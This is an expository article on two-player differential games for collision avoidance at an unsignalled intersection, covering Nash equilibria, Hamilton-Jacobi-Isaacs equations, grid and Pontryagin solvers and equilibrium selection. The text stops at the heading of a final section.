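# Learned Nash equilibrium policies for two-player collision avoidance

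## Two vehicles on a collision course as a game

Two cars approach an intersection that has no lights, signs or marked priority. If both hold their speed, they will reach the crossing at almost the same moment. Neither driver wants a crash, but each would rather not slow down, and each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. Engineers model such an encounter as a *differential game*, a continuous-time game in which each player's controls steer a state that follows known equations of motion. A solution of the game gives each vehicle a rule for braking and accelerating that takes the other vehicle's rule into account. Exact solutions take too long to compute on board, so researchers train neural networks in advance to approximate them, and the trained network is called a learned equilibrium policy.

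The same description fits two drones, or a robot and a person on a factory floor. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) note in *Approximating Discontinuous Nash Equilibrial Values of Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games* that a change of coordinates also gives roundabouts and unprotected left turns the same form as the intersection.

### The intersection game

*When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) set up the intersection that Yi Ren's group at Arizona State University has used as a test case ever since. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) describes it most fully.

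The *players* are the two drivers, or the two controllers that stand in for them. Each car follows its own road and cannot steer, so two numbers describe it: its position d along the road, in metres, and its speed v. The four numbers for both cars make up the *state* of the game. The equations of motion are

d′ = v,  v′ = u,

where the acceleration u is all that a player controls. It can lie anywhere between −5 m/s² (braking) and 10 m/s². For a road car these limits are lopsided the wrong way. An acceleration of 10 m/s² takes a car from rest to 100 km/h in under three seconds, while most cars can brake harder than 5 m/s². Speeding up to get across first is therefore easier in the model than in traffic.

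Each car starts 15 to 20 m along its road at 18 to 25 m/s (65 to 90 km/h). The game stops after 3 s, which is its *horizon*.

Each player's outcome is scored by a *loss*, where smaller is better. During the game, the loss grows by u² per second for effort and by 10,000 per second while both cars are inside the crossing. At the end, it increases by the square of the difference between the player's final speed and 18 m/s, and decreases by a millionth for each metre travelled. The sizes of these terms matter more than their exact form. Flat-out acceleration for the whole 3 s adds 300, while a tenth of a second of overlap in the crossing adds 1,000, so a player who can avoid a crash nearly always will.

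The players need not agree on what counts as a collision. An "aggressive" player is penalized only when both cars are actually in the crossing together. A "non-aggressive" player treats the crossing as if it began two car widths earlier for its own car, so a near miss may give this player a penalty in the thousands and the other player none. The group also chose starting positions that make conflict likely. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2024), in *Pontryagin Neural Operator for Solving General-Sum Differential Games with Parametric State Constraints*, computed equilibria from 600 starts. No run ended in a collision when both players used the true zone, but when both used the widest zone, 61% of runs violated it.

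### Policy, equilibrium, value and co-state

A *policy* is a rule that turns the current state and time into a control. For example, "brake at 3 m/s² whenever the other car is closer to the crossing" is a policy.

In a *zero-sum* game, such as chess, one player gains whatever the other loses. The intersection is a *general-sum* game, in which each player has its own loss and the two losses need not sum to zero. Both players have a large loss if they crash and almost none if they pass each other smoothly.

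A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can lower its own loss by switching to any other policy while the other player's policy stays fixed. The outcome need not be fair or minimize the total loss. The definition also assumes that each player knows the other's loss, which real drivers do not.

The *value* of a state, for one player, is the loss that player will still incur from there if both play the equilibrium. Consider a car that has already cleared the crossing and is doing 20 m/s, 2 m/s above its target, with 1 s left to run. Holding its speed takes no effort but adds 2² = 4 to its loss at the end. Braking at 2 m/s² reaches the target exactly but adds 4 for effort. The loss is smallest if the car brakes at 1 m/s², which adds 1 for effort and 1 for finishing at 19 m/s, so the value of the state is 2. At 21 m/s it would be 4.5.

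The *co-state* is minus the gradient of the value with respect to the state, so it measures how much a small change in each position or speed would help. For the car at 20 m/s, the value rises by 2 for each extra m/s, so the speed part of the co-state is −2. *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equilibrium acceleration in this game is half that number, clipped to the acceleration limits. Half of −2 is −1, which is the gentle braking found above. The co-state therefore gives a controller both the direction and the strength of the equilibrium acceleration.

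The value changes smoothly away from the crossing but can jump near it. A player faces a loss in the thousands from a state where a crash is unavoidable, but may face almost none from a state a metre away.

### Who goes first

A single point can represent both cars, with car 1's position on the horizontal axis and car 2's on the vertical. Both cars move forward, so the point travels up and to the right. The states with both cars in the crossing form a box. The point passes below the box if car 1 goes first and above it if car 2 does. Any gradual change in the cars' behaviour that turns one route into the other must produce a route through the box along the way.

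When the cars start level, both routes are equilibria. The table shows why, using illustrative round numbers. Each cell gives car 1's loss, then car 2's.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Car 1 goes** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0 and 10 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 10 and 0 | 10 or more each |

If car 1 goes and car 2 yields, car 2 would prefer to be in front, but going as well would raise its loss from 10 to 1,000. Car 1 gains nothing by yielding, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The outcome where car 2 goes and car 1 yields is also an equilibrium, for the same reasons. The other two outcomes are not, because in each of them either car would do better by switching alone.

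In their first experiments, Chen and colleagues' network had trouble learning the values for two aggressive cars with identical starts, with a relative error of 84% in the co-states. They gave the existence of two equilibria as one potential cause. Other settings also have multiple equilibria. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) proves that its two-car intersection game always has at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. It also warns that there are generally several and that different players prefer different ones, so the actions actually taken may not form an equilibrium. In *MultiNash-PF* (2024), two robots that head straight at each other can both swerve right or both swerve left, and another of its test set-ups has six equilibria.

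The cars can fail to resolve the conflict if each plays its part in a different equilibrium. If both try to go first, they crash. If both yield, starting level and braking equally, they stay level and the conflict remains. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) gives an example of the first case, in which two racing cars have two equilibria and collide because each assumes the one that gives it the most progress. It proposes agreeing on "rules of the road" before the race, in this case that the equilibrium better for the leading car prevails.

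*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) tests how often such a mismatch happens and how long it lasts, using a solver that computes equilibrium trajectories for several vehicles. Two cars at a motorway ramp each ran the solver separately, starting from deliberately very different first guesses. In about a third of 100 runs, the cars began with incompatible plans. In one example, each car planned to let the other in first, but 0.2 s later both had settled on the ramp car going ahead. Across all runs, the mismatches soon fell to 2 in 100, probably because, as the cars move, one of the two equilibria comes to require more acceleration or road than is available. In the runs that failed, each car typically kept to its own plan, so it is not clear that waiting longer would have helped.

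That is only partly reassuring, because both cars ran the same solver and replanned many times a second, which no human driver does. The Arizona State group chooses an equilibrium offline by keeping the one with the best total for the two players. Two cars with the same trained network then share a convention, but a car without that network does not share it. The rule also leaves a tie when two cars of the same type start exactly level, because their positions are symmetric.

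### Open-loop and feedback policies

An *open-loop* policy fixes a car's accelerations in advance as a function of time alone, while a *feedback* policy chooses them based on the current state. Suppose the equilibrium has car 2 yield, but its driver hesitates for half a second before braking. Under an open-loop policy, car 1 still enters the crossing on schedule, whereas under a feedback policy it reacts to where car 2 actually is.

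The distinction also changes what counts as an equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player compares its options assuming the other car follows a fixed schedule, whereas in a feedback equilibrium it assumes the other car follows a rule that responds to what the player does. The two equilibria can therefore differ, but do not always.

Open-loop equilibria are usually easier to find because a solver handles only one starting state. Le Cleac'h and colleagues compute them and compensate for their rigidity with *model predictive control*, in which they repeatedly solve the game from the latest state, as fast as possible, and carry out only the beginning of each plan.

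### Simpler models of the other driver

A game is an expensive way to think about one other car. There are cheaper ones, and each gives something up.

One approach is to treat the other driver as an adversary. The game becomes zero-sum, and the controller avoids every state from which an attacker could force a crash. The 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues describes this as the conventional route to safety but objects that it is often too cautious, since other road users are not always out to cause harm. Under the acceleration limits, a car now doing 18 m/s could be anywhere from 26 to 56 m further on in 2 s. A controller that must be safe against every choice of the other driver has to allow for that whole 30 m stretch. It can reduce this margin by reacting as the other car moves, but it still has to plan for a driver who would accept a loss of thousands to hit it. The resulting safety guarantee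 does not depend on guessing anyone's motives, and worst-case reachability analysis builds on it.

Another approach is to predict the other car's path first and then plan around it, as if it were a moving obstacle. This ignores the other driver's reaction. Drivers merging into dense traffic rely on someone slowing down to let them in, but a planner that treats the predicted paths as fixed cannot account for this. It may find every route unsafe and stop, which roboticists call the *frozen robot* problem. Le Cleac'h and colleagues reproduced it at a ramp onto a crowded motorway. Their baseline controller, which assumed that all the other cars would hold a constant speed, froze in 85% of 100 simulated merges. With the game solver in the same loop, the car merged between the others in 96%.

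The baseline assumed constant speed, which is about the crudest forecast available, so the 85% probably overstates the trouble with prediction in general. But even a better forecast, if it ignores how other drivers respond, misses the driver who slows down because another car is edging in.

The game can also be asymmetric, as in a *Stackelberg* game, where a leader commits first and a follower responds. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue against this model for open-loop driving because, if each player's loss depends only on its own motion, the leader leaves all collision avoidance to the follower. The Nash equilibrium treats both cars alike, which seems a better description of two strangers at a crossing where neither has priority.

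### What a controller needs

The controller needs an acceleration for every state that can arise, at every time within the horizon. Solving for one equilibrium from one starting state is not enough. The other driver will depart from the plan and sensors will be slightly off, so the cars will soon be in a state that the solution does not cover.

The vehicle must also compute its controls quickly. In *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) write that safety-critical interaction requires around 500 controls per second, or one every 2 ms, and that existing solvers produce at most 60. The 500 figure is weakly supported, because the group cites its own 2023 paper, which reports it as the rate its trained networks make possible rather than a required one. A car at 18 m/s covers 30 cm between controls at 60 per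 second and under 4 cm at 500, and it is not obvious that an intersection requires the finer step.

Each vehicle has to choose its action within milliseconds from any state, including the near-collisions where the value jumps. One way to do this is to compute the equilibrium policy in advance and store it as a function of five numbers: two positions, two speeds and the time. The policy comes from the players' values, which satisfy a pair of coupled partial differential equations, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations.

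## The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations and the cost of solving them on a grid

At the end of the game, each player's value is its loss for final speed, less the tiny credit for distance. *Dynamic programming* computes the value at every earlier moment by working backwards in short time steps, and this leads to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations.

### One short step backwards

Let x stand for the joint state (d₁, v₁, d₂, v₂) and f for its rate of change. Player 1 has a value V₁, a loss per second l₁ and a loss at the end g₁. Suppose car 2 follows its equilibrium policy u₂*, and car 1 holds some acceleration u₁ for a short time h. Over that time player 1 incurs a loss of about h·l₁, and the state moves to about x + h·f. The loss still to come is, by definition, the value of the new state. Player 1 picks the acceleration that makes the sum smallest:

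V₁(x, t) = min over u₁ of [ h·l₁ + V₁(x + h·f, t + h) ]

When h is small, the value of the new state differs from V₁(x, t) by h times the sum of two rates. One is ∂V₁/∂t, the rate at which the value changes with time alone. The other is ∇V₁·f, the rate at which it changes because the state moves, where ∇V₁ lists the four slopes of V₁, one for each number in the state. Cancelling V₁(x, t) on both sides and dividing by h leaves

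−∂V₁/∂t = min over u₁ of [ l₁ + ∇V₁·f(x, u₁, u₂*) ],  with V₁ = g₁ at the end.

Player 2's equation is the same with the indices swapped. Together they are the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs* (HJI) equations of the game.

For the intersection, the minimum has a simple formula. Only u₁² and u₁·∂V₁/∂v₁ contain player 1's acceleration, and their sum is smallest at u₁* = −½ ∂V₁/∂v₁, which is the rule of half the co-state again. Away from the limits, player 1's equation becomes

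−∂V₁/∂t = v₁ ∂V₁/∂d₁ + v₂ ∂V₁/∂d₂ − ¼(∂V₁/∂v₁)² − ½(∂V₁/∂v₂)(∂V₂/∂v₂) + 10,000 c₁,

where c₁ is 1 while the cars are in what player 1 counts as a collision, and 0 otherwise. The fourth term contains player 2's value. Neither equation can be solved without the other.

We can check the equation using the car that had already cleared the crossing. With s seconds left, its value is (v − 18)²/(1 + s), which gives the 2 and 4.5 found earlier for 20 and 21 m/s. If we ignore the credit for distance, both sides of the equation equal −(v − 18)²/(1 + s)².

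Sign conventions differ across this literature, and some papers mix them. Bressan's *Noncooperative Differential Games* uses payoffs, which players want to be large, so its equations have a maximum where the loss form has a minimum. Zhang and colleagues define the value as a loss in their 2023 paper but print the equation in payoff form, as the maximum of ∇V·f − l, and keep the loss as the end condition. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues does the same. Taken literally, this mixture would make the car at 20 m/s accelerate at 1 m/s² instead of braking. Their trained controllers do avoid most collisions, so the error is presumably in the printed formula and not in the code. Many papers also write the equations with the *Hamiltonian*, which is the co-state times f, minus l. The equilibrium control maximises it, which is equivalent to minimising the bracket above.

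### The zero-sum case has a settled theory

In a zero-sum game, V₂ = −V₁, so one function describes both players and the two equations reduce to one, with a minimum over one player's control and a maximum over the other's. This equation still needs care because its solutions usually have kinks, where the slopes do not exist.

A function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere without being the correct value function. For example, a robot moving at speed 1 in a corridor with exits at x = −1 and x = 1 can reach the nearest exit in time V = 1 − |x|, which satisfies |V′| = 1 everywhere except at the peak in the middle. A zigzag that also drops to zero in the middle satisfies the same equation except at its corners, but it wrongly gives a robot there an exit time of zero.

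Crandall and Lions (1983) found a rule that rules out the zigzag. In this example, any smooth curve that touches V from above must have a slope between −1 and 1 at that point, and any that touches it from below must have a slope of at least 1 in absolute value. The zigzag fails because a horizontal line, whose slope is zero, can touch its dip from below. The peak passes because no smooth curve can touch it from below. A function that passes this test everywhere is a *viscosity solution*.

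Evans and Souganidis (1984) showed that the values of zero-sum differential games are viscosity solutions of their HJI equations. By the comparison principle for viscosity solutions, if one solution is less than or equal to another everywhere at the end of the game, the same is true at every earlier time. It follows that the solution is unique. It is also stable, meaning that a small change in the losses produces only a small change in the value.

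### The general-sum case does not

Starr and Ho (1969) extended differential games to the general-sum case, where the comparison principle fails because a change in player 2's value alters how player 2 drives, which can make player 1 better or worse off. Bressan and Priuli wrote in *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* that there were no general theorems on whether the resulting system of equations has a solution, or only one solution. Even for games that run forever with a single state variable, they found cases with exactly one solution and cases with infinitely many.

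Games that end at a fixed time have a worse problem than multiplicity. In *Semi-cooperative Strategies for Differential Games*, Bressan and Shen (2004) studied how a small ripple added to the two values changes over time. If the equations are *hyperbolic*, the ripple travels but stays small. Otherwise it grows exponentially, and finer ripples grow faster, so there is no limit to how much an arbitrarily small error can grow in an arbitrarily short time. This makes the problem *ill-posed*, which Bressan and Shen showed is the normal case once the state has two or more dimensions.

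Their second example has the same form as two cars whose accelerations enter the motion separately, so it applies to the intersection almost unchanged. Here a is ∂V₁/∂v₂, the rate at which player 1's value changes with the other car's speed, and b is ∂V₂/∂v₁. A ripple that varies with k₁ cycles per m/s in v₁ and k₂ in v₂ grows if a·b·k₁·k₂ is negative. Since k₁ and k₂ can have either sign, some ripple always grows unless a or b is zero.

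Suppose a and b both have magnitude 1, so that an extra 1 m/s from one car changes the other's value by 1. A ripple that repeats every 0.5 m/s in both speeds then grows about 535-fold in one second, and one that repeats every 0.25 m/s grows nearly 290,000-fold.

Two things limit the exponential growth. Once a car has cleared the crossing, its value no longer depends on the other car's speed, so a or b is zero. And when a car is already braking or accelerating at its limit, a small change in its value does not change its control, so the growth stops. Bressan and Shen's theorem assumes controls without limits. The problem remains where the cars are still in conflict and at least partly free to choose their controls, which is where an accurate solution matters most for control.

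Zero-sum games avoid this problem because each player's control is already the worst possible for the other. A small change in it therefore makes no first-order difference to the other's value, and the terms that make the ripple grow vanish, as Bressan shows. For games with one state dimension, *Small BV Solutions of Hyperbolic Non-cooperative Differential Games* (Bressan and Shen, 2003) also gives conditions under which the equations yield an equilibrium. Games with linear motion, quadratic losses and unlimited controls have solutions too, at least for a short time before the end, because the values are quadratic polynomials and only their coefficients have to be found. The intersection game would belong to this class without its collision penalty and acceleration limits.

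Bressan and Shen conclude that solutions are so sensitive to small changes that the model has "no predictive power". They consider two remedies. One is to add random noise to the motion, which has a stabilising effect. The other is to let the players cooperate a little, choosing at each moment the controls that improve on the Nash outcome by the same amount for both. The Arizona State group's rule, which keeps the equilibrium with the best total, is a weaker measure because it chooses among Nash equilibria and leaves the equations unchanged.

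Zhang and colleagues claim too much when they write in 2023, and again in 2024, that the values of two-player general-sum games are viscosity solutions to the HJI equations. They cite Crandall and Lions, whose theory is about a single equation. The statement can be defended in a narrow sense, because if an equilibrium exists and player 2's policy is fixed at u₂*, player 1 faces an ordinary control problem whose value solves one equation. But this argument assumes that the equilibrium exists, and it does not establish the uniqueness or stability that readers will associate with viscosity solutions. The 2024 paper does cite an existence result for general-sum games with state constraints, by Zhang and others (2018), but existence alone would not rule out a second solution or an unstable one.

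For a learned policy, a small error in the equations therefore does not guarantee a small error in the value. A network could satisfy both equations nearly everywhere and still be far from the intended equilibrium.

### Where the value jumps

Collision avoidance adds a difficulty that zero-sum games share, which is that a small change in starting position can change a player's loss sharply. Suppose car 2 has stalled in the crossing and car 1 approaches at 20 m/s. Braking at the full 5 m/s², car 1 covers 37.5 m in the 3 s of the game. If it starts 38 m away, it can stay out of the crossing with a loss of at most 244, of which 75 is for effort and 169 is for ending at 5 m/s instead of 18 m/s. If it starts 37 m away, it enters the crossing at least about 0.095 s before the end whatever it does, and the collision penalty alone is at least about 950.

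The value rises from below 244 to above 950 within one metre of road. With a penalty per second of overlap, this rise is steep but continuous. If avoiding collision is instead a hard constraint, as in the original formulation by Zhang and colleagues, the value on the near side is infinite, so the value function is discontinuous.

In general-sum games, a player's value can also jump without a collision. When two equilibria exist, the rule for choosing between them switches at some line in the state space, for example where the cars are level. On one side car 1 goes first, losing 0 while car 2 loses 10 in the earlier table, and on the other side car 1 yields and the losses swap. The total is the same on both sides, but each player's value jumps by 10. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because all its equilibria give the same value.

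Both kinds of jump cause trouble for a controller that uses slopes to steer, because the slope does not exist on the line of the jump, and near the line it depends on which side the estimate comes from. Treating the loss a player is still willing to incur as an extra state variable can remove the collision jump, but it greatly increases the computation needed on a grid.

### How a grid solver works

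The standard numerical approach is the *level-set method*, named after its original use, which was to track a moving boundary as the set of points where a function equals zero. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm for one value function, and Zhang and colleagues extended its software to the two coupled values of the intersection game.

1. Lay a regular grid over the state space and set the value at every point to the loss at the end of the game.
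2. At each point, estimate the slopes of the value from neighbouring points. There are two estimates in each direction, one from the points on the left and one from those on the right. Better schemes favour the side where the value is smoother, to avoid measuring a slope across a kink.
3. Use the slopes to find the equilibrium controls, and from these the rate at which the value changes. In a general-sum game, both players' slopes have to be ready before either value can be updated.
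4. Add *artificial dissipation*, a correction proportional to the gap between the left and right slopes. It smooths out oscillations that would otherwise build up, and also blurs sharp edges.
5. Choose a time step short enough that the state cannot cross more than about one cell, then move the values back by that step.
6. Repeat until the start of the game.

The dissipation may hide the instability on a coarse grid, because it damps the finest ripples most, and these grow fastest in the ill-posed regions. Refining the grid weakens the dissipation. Bressan and Shen studied a similar smoothing term in a one-dimensional example. As they made it smaller, they found solutions in which both players switch their controls faster and faster, and even these were unstable.

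The only check on the intersection game is mildly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues compared the grid values with values computed one trajectory at a time from Pontryagin's principle, which gives conditions for a single optimal path. The difference shrank when they refined the grid spacing from 0.5 to 0.3, the finest their hardware supported. However, two spacings are too few to show what value the difference approaches. They also checked only two aggressive players, both starting at 18 m/s, and left the collision penalty out of the values. The two methods did not have to agree, because the trajectories are open-loop equilibria and the grid gives feedback equilibria. Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* that the two can differ substantially even in linear-quadratic games.

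### What the grid costs

Within the 3 s of the game, the cars can reach positions from about 15 to 105 m and speeds from about 15 to 32 m/s. A grid with a spacing of 0.3 m and 0.3 m/s needs 300 positions and 57 speeds for each car, or about 290 million points for the two together. The time step can be at most about 3.6 ms, so the solver needs about 840 steps. It updates two values at every grid point in each step, which makes about 5 × 10¹¹ updates. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 16 and the number of steps by 2, so the work grows 32-fold.

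The group smooths the edge of its collision zone over about 0.9 m, so a 0.3 m grid has about three steps across that edge and is not excessively fine.

Adding dimensions enlarges the grid far more than refining the spacing does. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the *curse of dimensionality*. With 100 points in each dimension and 4 bytes for each number, storing one player's value at one moment takes 4 × 100^d bytes in d dimensions.

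| State dimensions | Example | Grid points | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | two cars that cannot steer | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 8 | two cars with two coordinates, a heading and a speed each | 10¹⁶ | 40 petabytes |
| 12 | two drones with three coordinates and three velocities each | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ bytes |

The Arizona State papers call these games 5D, 9D and 13D because they count time as a dimension. A grid solver does not need to store the time dimension while it runs, since it can discard each set of values once it has computed the next.

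Changing coordinates sometimes reduces the number of state variables. Two aircraft, each described by its horizontal position and heading, have six state variables between them, but three are enough if only their relative position and heading matter. The intersection game needs all four of its variables because each car's speed and its distance to a fixed crossing both matter.

Bui and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. A grid with 25 points per dimension takes up 1 GB in six dimensions and 24 GB in seven, not counting a second copy for the solver. Over the intersection's 90 m of road, 25 points would be nearly 4 m apart, so a six-dimensional solution at that resolution would be very crude for avoiding collisions.

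Graphics cards have since made smaller problems much faster to solve. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves zero-sum pursuit games on a single workstation card. The times below are for one complete solution.

| Solver | Hardware | Grid | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bui and colleagues | 16-thread desktop processor | 100³ | 0.56 s |
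| Bui and colleagues | same | 60⁴ | 19 s |
| Bui and colleagues | same | 25⁶ | 24 hours |
| Weekly and Bayen | one graphics card | 51³ | 9 ms |
| Weekly and Bayen | same | 31⁴ | 16 ms |
| Weekly and Bayen | same | 51⁴ | 222 ms |

The rows describe different problems, so comparisons between them are rough. Bui and colleagues also report 7 s for a five-dimensional grid with eight times as many points as the four-dimensional one that took 19 s, and 0.72 s for the same grid size in another comparison. Weekly and Bayen's last two rows are for the same game and are more regular. Going from 31 to 51 points per dimension gives about 7 times as many points and 1.6 times as many steps, which predicts a 12-fold increase in time. The measured increase is 13.5-fold.

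They acknowledge that the exponential growth remains, writing that "we only move the constants". At the speed of their 51⁴ run, a grid of 10¹⁶ points would take more than ten years, even if a card could hold it in memory. Above four dimensions, they recommend splitting the problem into smaller ones or learning an approximate value function.

A grid is now practical for the four-dimensional intersection, though. If the time for the same run is scaled only by the number of points, 290 million points would take about 10 s per player, and somewhat longer with the extra time steps. The argument that solving the game on a grid takes too much computation therefore depends on the eight- and twelve-dimensional cases, and on games in which the players' preferences also vary.

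### Solving in advance and looking up the answer

A ten-second solve is too slow for a car 3 s from the crossing, but an engineer can solve the equations in advance and store the equilibrium accelerations in a table. On board, the controller finds the grid cell that contains the current state and averages the accelerations stored at its 16 corners for the times just before and after the current time. Reading and averaging these 32 numbers fits easily into the 2 ms cycle of a 500 Hz control loop.

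The table needs a copy of the policy for every 0.1 s of the game. At a grid spacing of 0.3, storing one car's accelerations for the whole game takes about 36 GB. If each player's collision zone can also take ten sizes, the table grows a hundredfold to 3.6 TB.

Averaging also fails where the policy jumps. If the policy is to brake hard at the corners on one side of the jump and accelerate fully at those on the other, the average may be to hold speed, which could be the only choice that leads to a crash.

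A stored table is also valid only for the losses, limits and motion that the engineer assumed. Weekly and Bayen raise this objection to precomputed safety sets, which mark the states from which a worst-case opponent could force a collision. Wind, a slippery road or a new obstacle makes such a set out of date, so they solve again at every control step. In four dimensions the 31⁴ grid allows 61 updates a second, but over the intersection's range its points would be 3 m apart, more than three times the width of the smoothed collision edge. The update rate is also for one value function, and a general-sum game has two.

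A neural network can replace the table. The networks in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper have three hidden layers of 64 units, or about 9,000 numbers (35 kB) for the intersection. They still need training data, and one source is equilibrium trajectories, which can be computed without a grid, from one starting state at a time.

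## Computing one equilibrium at a time with Pontryagin's principle

*Pontryagin's principle* describes one optimal trajectory instead of the values at every state, so it needs only ordinary differential equations in time. The Arizona State group uses it to compute the open-loop equilibria used to train its networks.

### The equations for two cars

Each player has a co-state with two parts that matter here, λd for its own car's position and λv for its own car's speed. (The parts for the other car play no role, because in an open-loop game a player cannot influence the other car's motion.) Let φ be the player's collision loss per second. For each player, Zhang and colleagues give these equations in their 2025 paper on the equilibrial Hamiltonian:

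d′ = v,  v′ = u,
λd′ = ∂φ/∂d,  λv′ = −λd,
u = ½ λv, clipped to the acceleration limits.

The position part changes only while a small shift of the car would change its collision loss. The speed part accumulates the position part over time, because extra speed now adds distance later.

The starting positions and speeds are known. At the end of the game, the co-state must equal minus the gradient of the end loss, so λd = 0.000001 and λv = −2(v − 18). For two cars, this gives a *boundary value problem* (BVP) with eight unknown functions of time, four conditions at the start and four at the end. The two cars' equations are coupled because φ depends on both positions.

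A simulation cannot simply run forward from the start, because it would need the starting co-states, and those are unknown.

### How a solver finds the trajectory

For the car that has already cleared the crossing at 20 m/s with 1 s left, λd is practically zero, so λv stays constant and is the only unknown. With a first guess of λv = −3, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and finishes at 18.5 m/s, where the end condition requires λv = −1. The error, guess minus required value, is −2. Raising the guess by 1 raises the error by 2, so the next guess should be −2. The car then brakes at 1 m/s² and finishes at 19 m/s, and the end condition holds.

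This correction is a step of *Newton's method*, which approximates the relation between guess and error by a straight line and solves for the guess that gives zero error. One step was enough here because the relation is exactly linear. Near the crossing it is strongly curved, and a tiny change in a starting co-state can change whether the cars meet, so guessing the starting co-states and simulating forward is fragile.

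The group uses a standard solver by Kierzenka and Shampine (2001), which adjusts the whole trajectory together:

1. Divide the 3 s into short intervals and guess all eight functions at the dividing points.
2. Join the points with cubic curves. Measure how far the curves miss the differential equations inside each interval, and how far their ends miss the eight conditions.
3. Take a Newton step that changes all the values at once to reduce these errors, and repeat until the errors are small.
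4. Check the error between the points, add points where it is too large, and go back to step 2.

Newton's method usually converges to a solution near its first guess and can fail to converge, and both weaknesses matter in this game.

### Why the collision penalty has to be soft

In the game as first stated, the collision loss is 10,000 per second inside the crossing and 0 outside, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the edge, where it is infinite. A solver checks the equations at a finite number of times, and a car is almost never exactly on the edge at one of them. The solver would find ∂φ/∂d = 0 throughout and return trajectories in which the two cars ignore each other.

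Zhang and colleagues replace the sharp edges with *sigmoids*, which are S-shaped curves that rise smoothly from 0 to 1. If the crossing runs from a to b along a car's road, the softened indicator for that car is

s(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−5(d − a))) × 1/(1 + e^(5(d − b))),

and the collision loss is 10,000 · s(d₁) · s(d₂) per second. A non-aggressive player has a smaller a for its own car.

The 5 is the *shape parameter*, in units of 1/m. It produces the 0.9 m edge mentioned earlier, measured from 10% to 90% of the full penalty. With a shape parameter of 50, the edge would be 9 cm wide, and a car at 20 m/s would cross it in about 4 ms. With a shape parameter of 1, the edge would be more than 4 m wide, and a car waiting 2 m short of an occupied crossing would incur a penalty of almost 1,200 per second. The group chose 5 by trial because the solver converges at that value.

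Softening the penalty changes the game slightly. A car 1 m outside the edge, while the other is fully inside, now incurs a penalty of 67 per second, and a car half a metre outside incurs about 760 per second. Passing 1 m clear for 0.2 s adds about 13 to the loss, as much as braking at 2.5 m/s² for 2 s, so equilibrium cars leave a little more room than they need. The penalty also remains finite, so, unlike with a hard constraint, a player could in principle clip the corner of the crossing for a few milliseconds if avoiding it took enough effort.

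### Four first guesses

Pontryagin's conditions hold at any *local* optimum, where no small change of plan helps, but a Nash equilibrium requires that no change helps, including a switch from going second to going first. In the picture of one point passing above or below a box, the solver's small corrections rarely move the route to the other side of the box, so its first guess largely determines which car goes first.

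Zhang and colleagues (2023) run the solver from four initial guesses, in which each car either brakes at 5 m/s² or accelerates at 10 m/s² throughout. The two guesses in which one car brakes and the other accelerates establish early which car goes first, since cars that start level at 20 m/s are 7.5 m apart after one second. The other two, in which both cars brake or both accelerate, are useful mainly when one car starts ahead. Of the solutions found, the group keeps the one with the best sum of values, meaning the lowest total loss.

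The four guesses may miss some equilibria, and the rule does not check that the solution it selects is an equilibrium. One could check this by holding car 2's trajectory fixed and searching all of car 1's options, including those on the other side of the box, then doing the same for car 2. Comparing totals instead takes less computation, and it will usually discard a solution in which a car far ahead waits for no reason, because letting that car go first lowers the total.

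### What two drivers would have to agree on

The group calls the solution it keeps a "Pareto optimal" Nash equilibrium, meaning that no alternative is better for one player without being worse for the other. This is true among the solutions found, because an alternative that was better for one player and no worse for the other would have a lower total. But more than one equilibrium can be Pareto optimal. For two cars that start level, "car 1 first" and "car 2 first" both are, so the choice between them depends only on the total.

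Picking the equilibrium with the smallest total loss requires a common scale for the two players' losses, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not include. If one equilibrium gives players 1 and 2 losses of 0 and 10, and another gives them 12 and 0, the rule picks the first. If player 2's loss is measured in units half as large, the first equilibrium's losses become 0 and 20, and the rule picks the second, although neither player's preferences have changed. This seems harmless in the intersection game because both players have the same loss apart from the size of the collision zone. It would matter for a lorry and a motorcycle, whose effort and delay have no natural common scale.

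To follow the rule, two real drivers would need to know both losses, find the same set of equilibria, add the losses on the same scale and accept the result even when it meant going second. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) doubt that this happens. Their *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* finds two equilibria for two players whose paths cross, and in each the player who goes first has the lower loss. They add that even where one equilibrium is best for everyone, expecting others to find it "may be overly optimistic". The problem is still open, and *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes it as long-standing. That paper also argues that no single quantity ranks joint manoeuvres in a general-sum game, which is an objection to any rule based on a sum.

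Peters and colleagues have the robot watch the other players instead. It solves the game from 50 random initial guesses, predicts the next positions under each solution, and gives more weight to the solutions that predict the observed motion well. Every 0.1 s it updates the weights and follows its own part in the most likely equilibrium. In 100 simulated encounters between three players, all three had lower losses than when the robot stuck to one equilibrium chosen at random. The simulated humans always played some equilibrium and always agreed with each other on which one, so the result is weak evidence about real pedestrians or drivers. It does show that the choice of equilibrium affects everyone's loss and that a robot can often infer it from motion.

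The Arizona State data excludes the solutions that the rule discarded, so a network trained on it cannot make this kind of inference about a driver who is playing one of those solutions.

### Five to thirty seconds for each start

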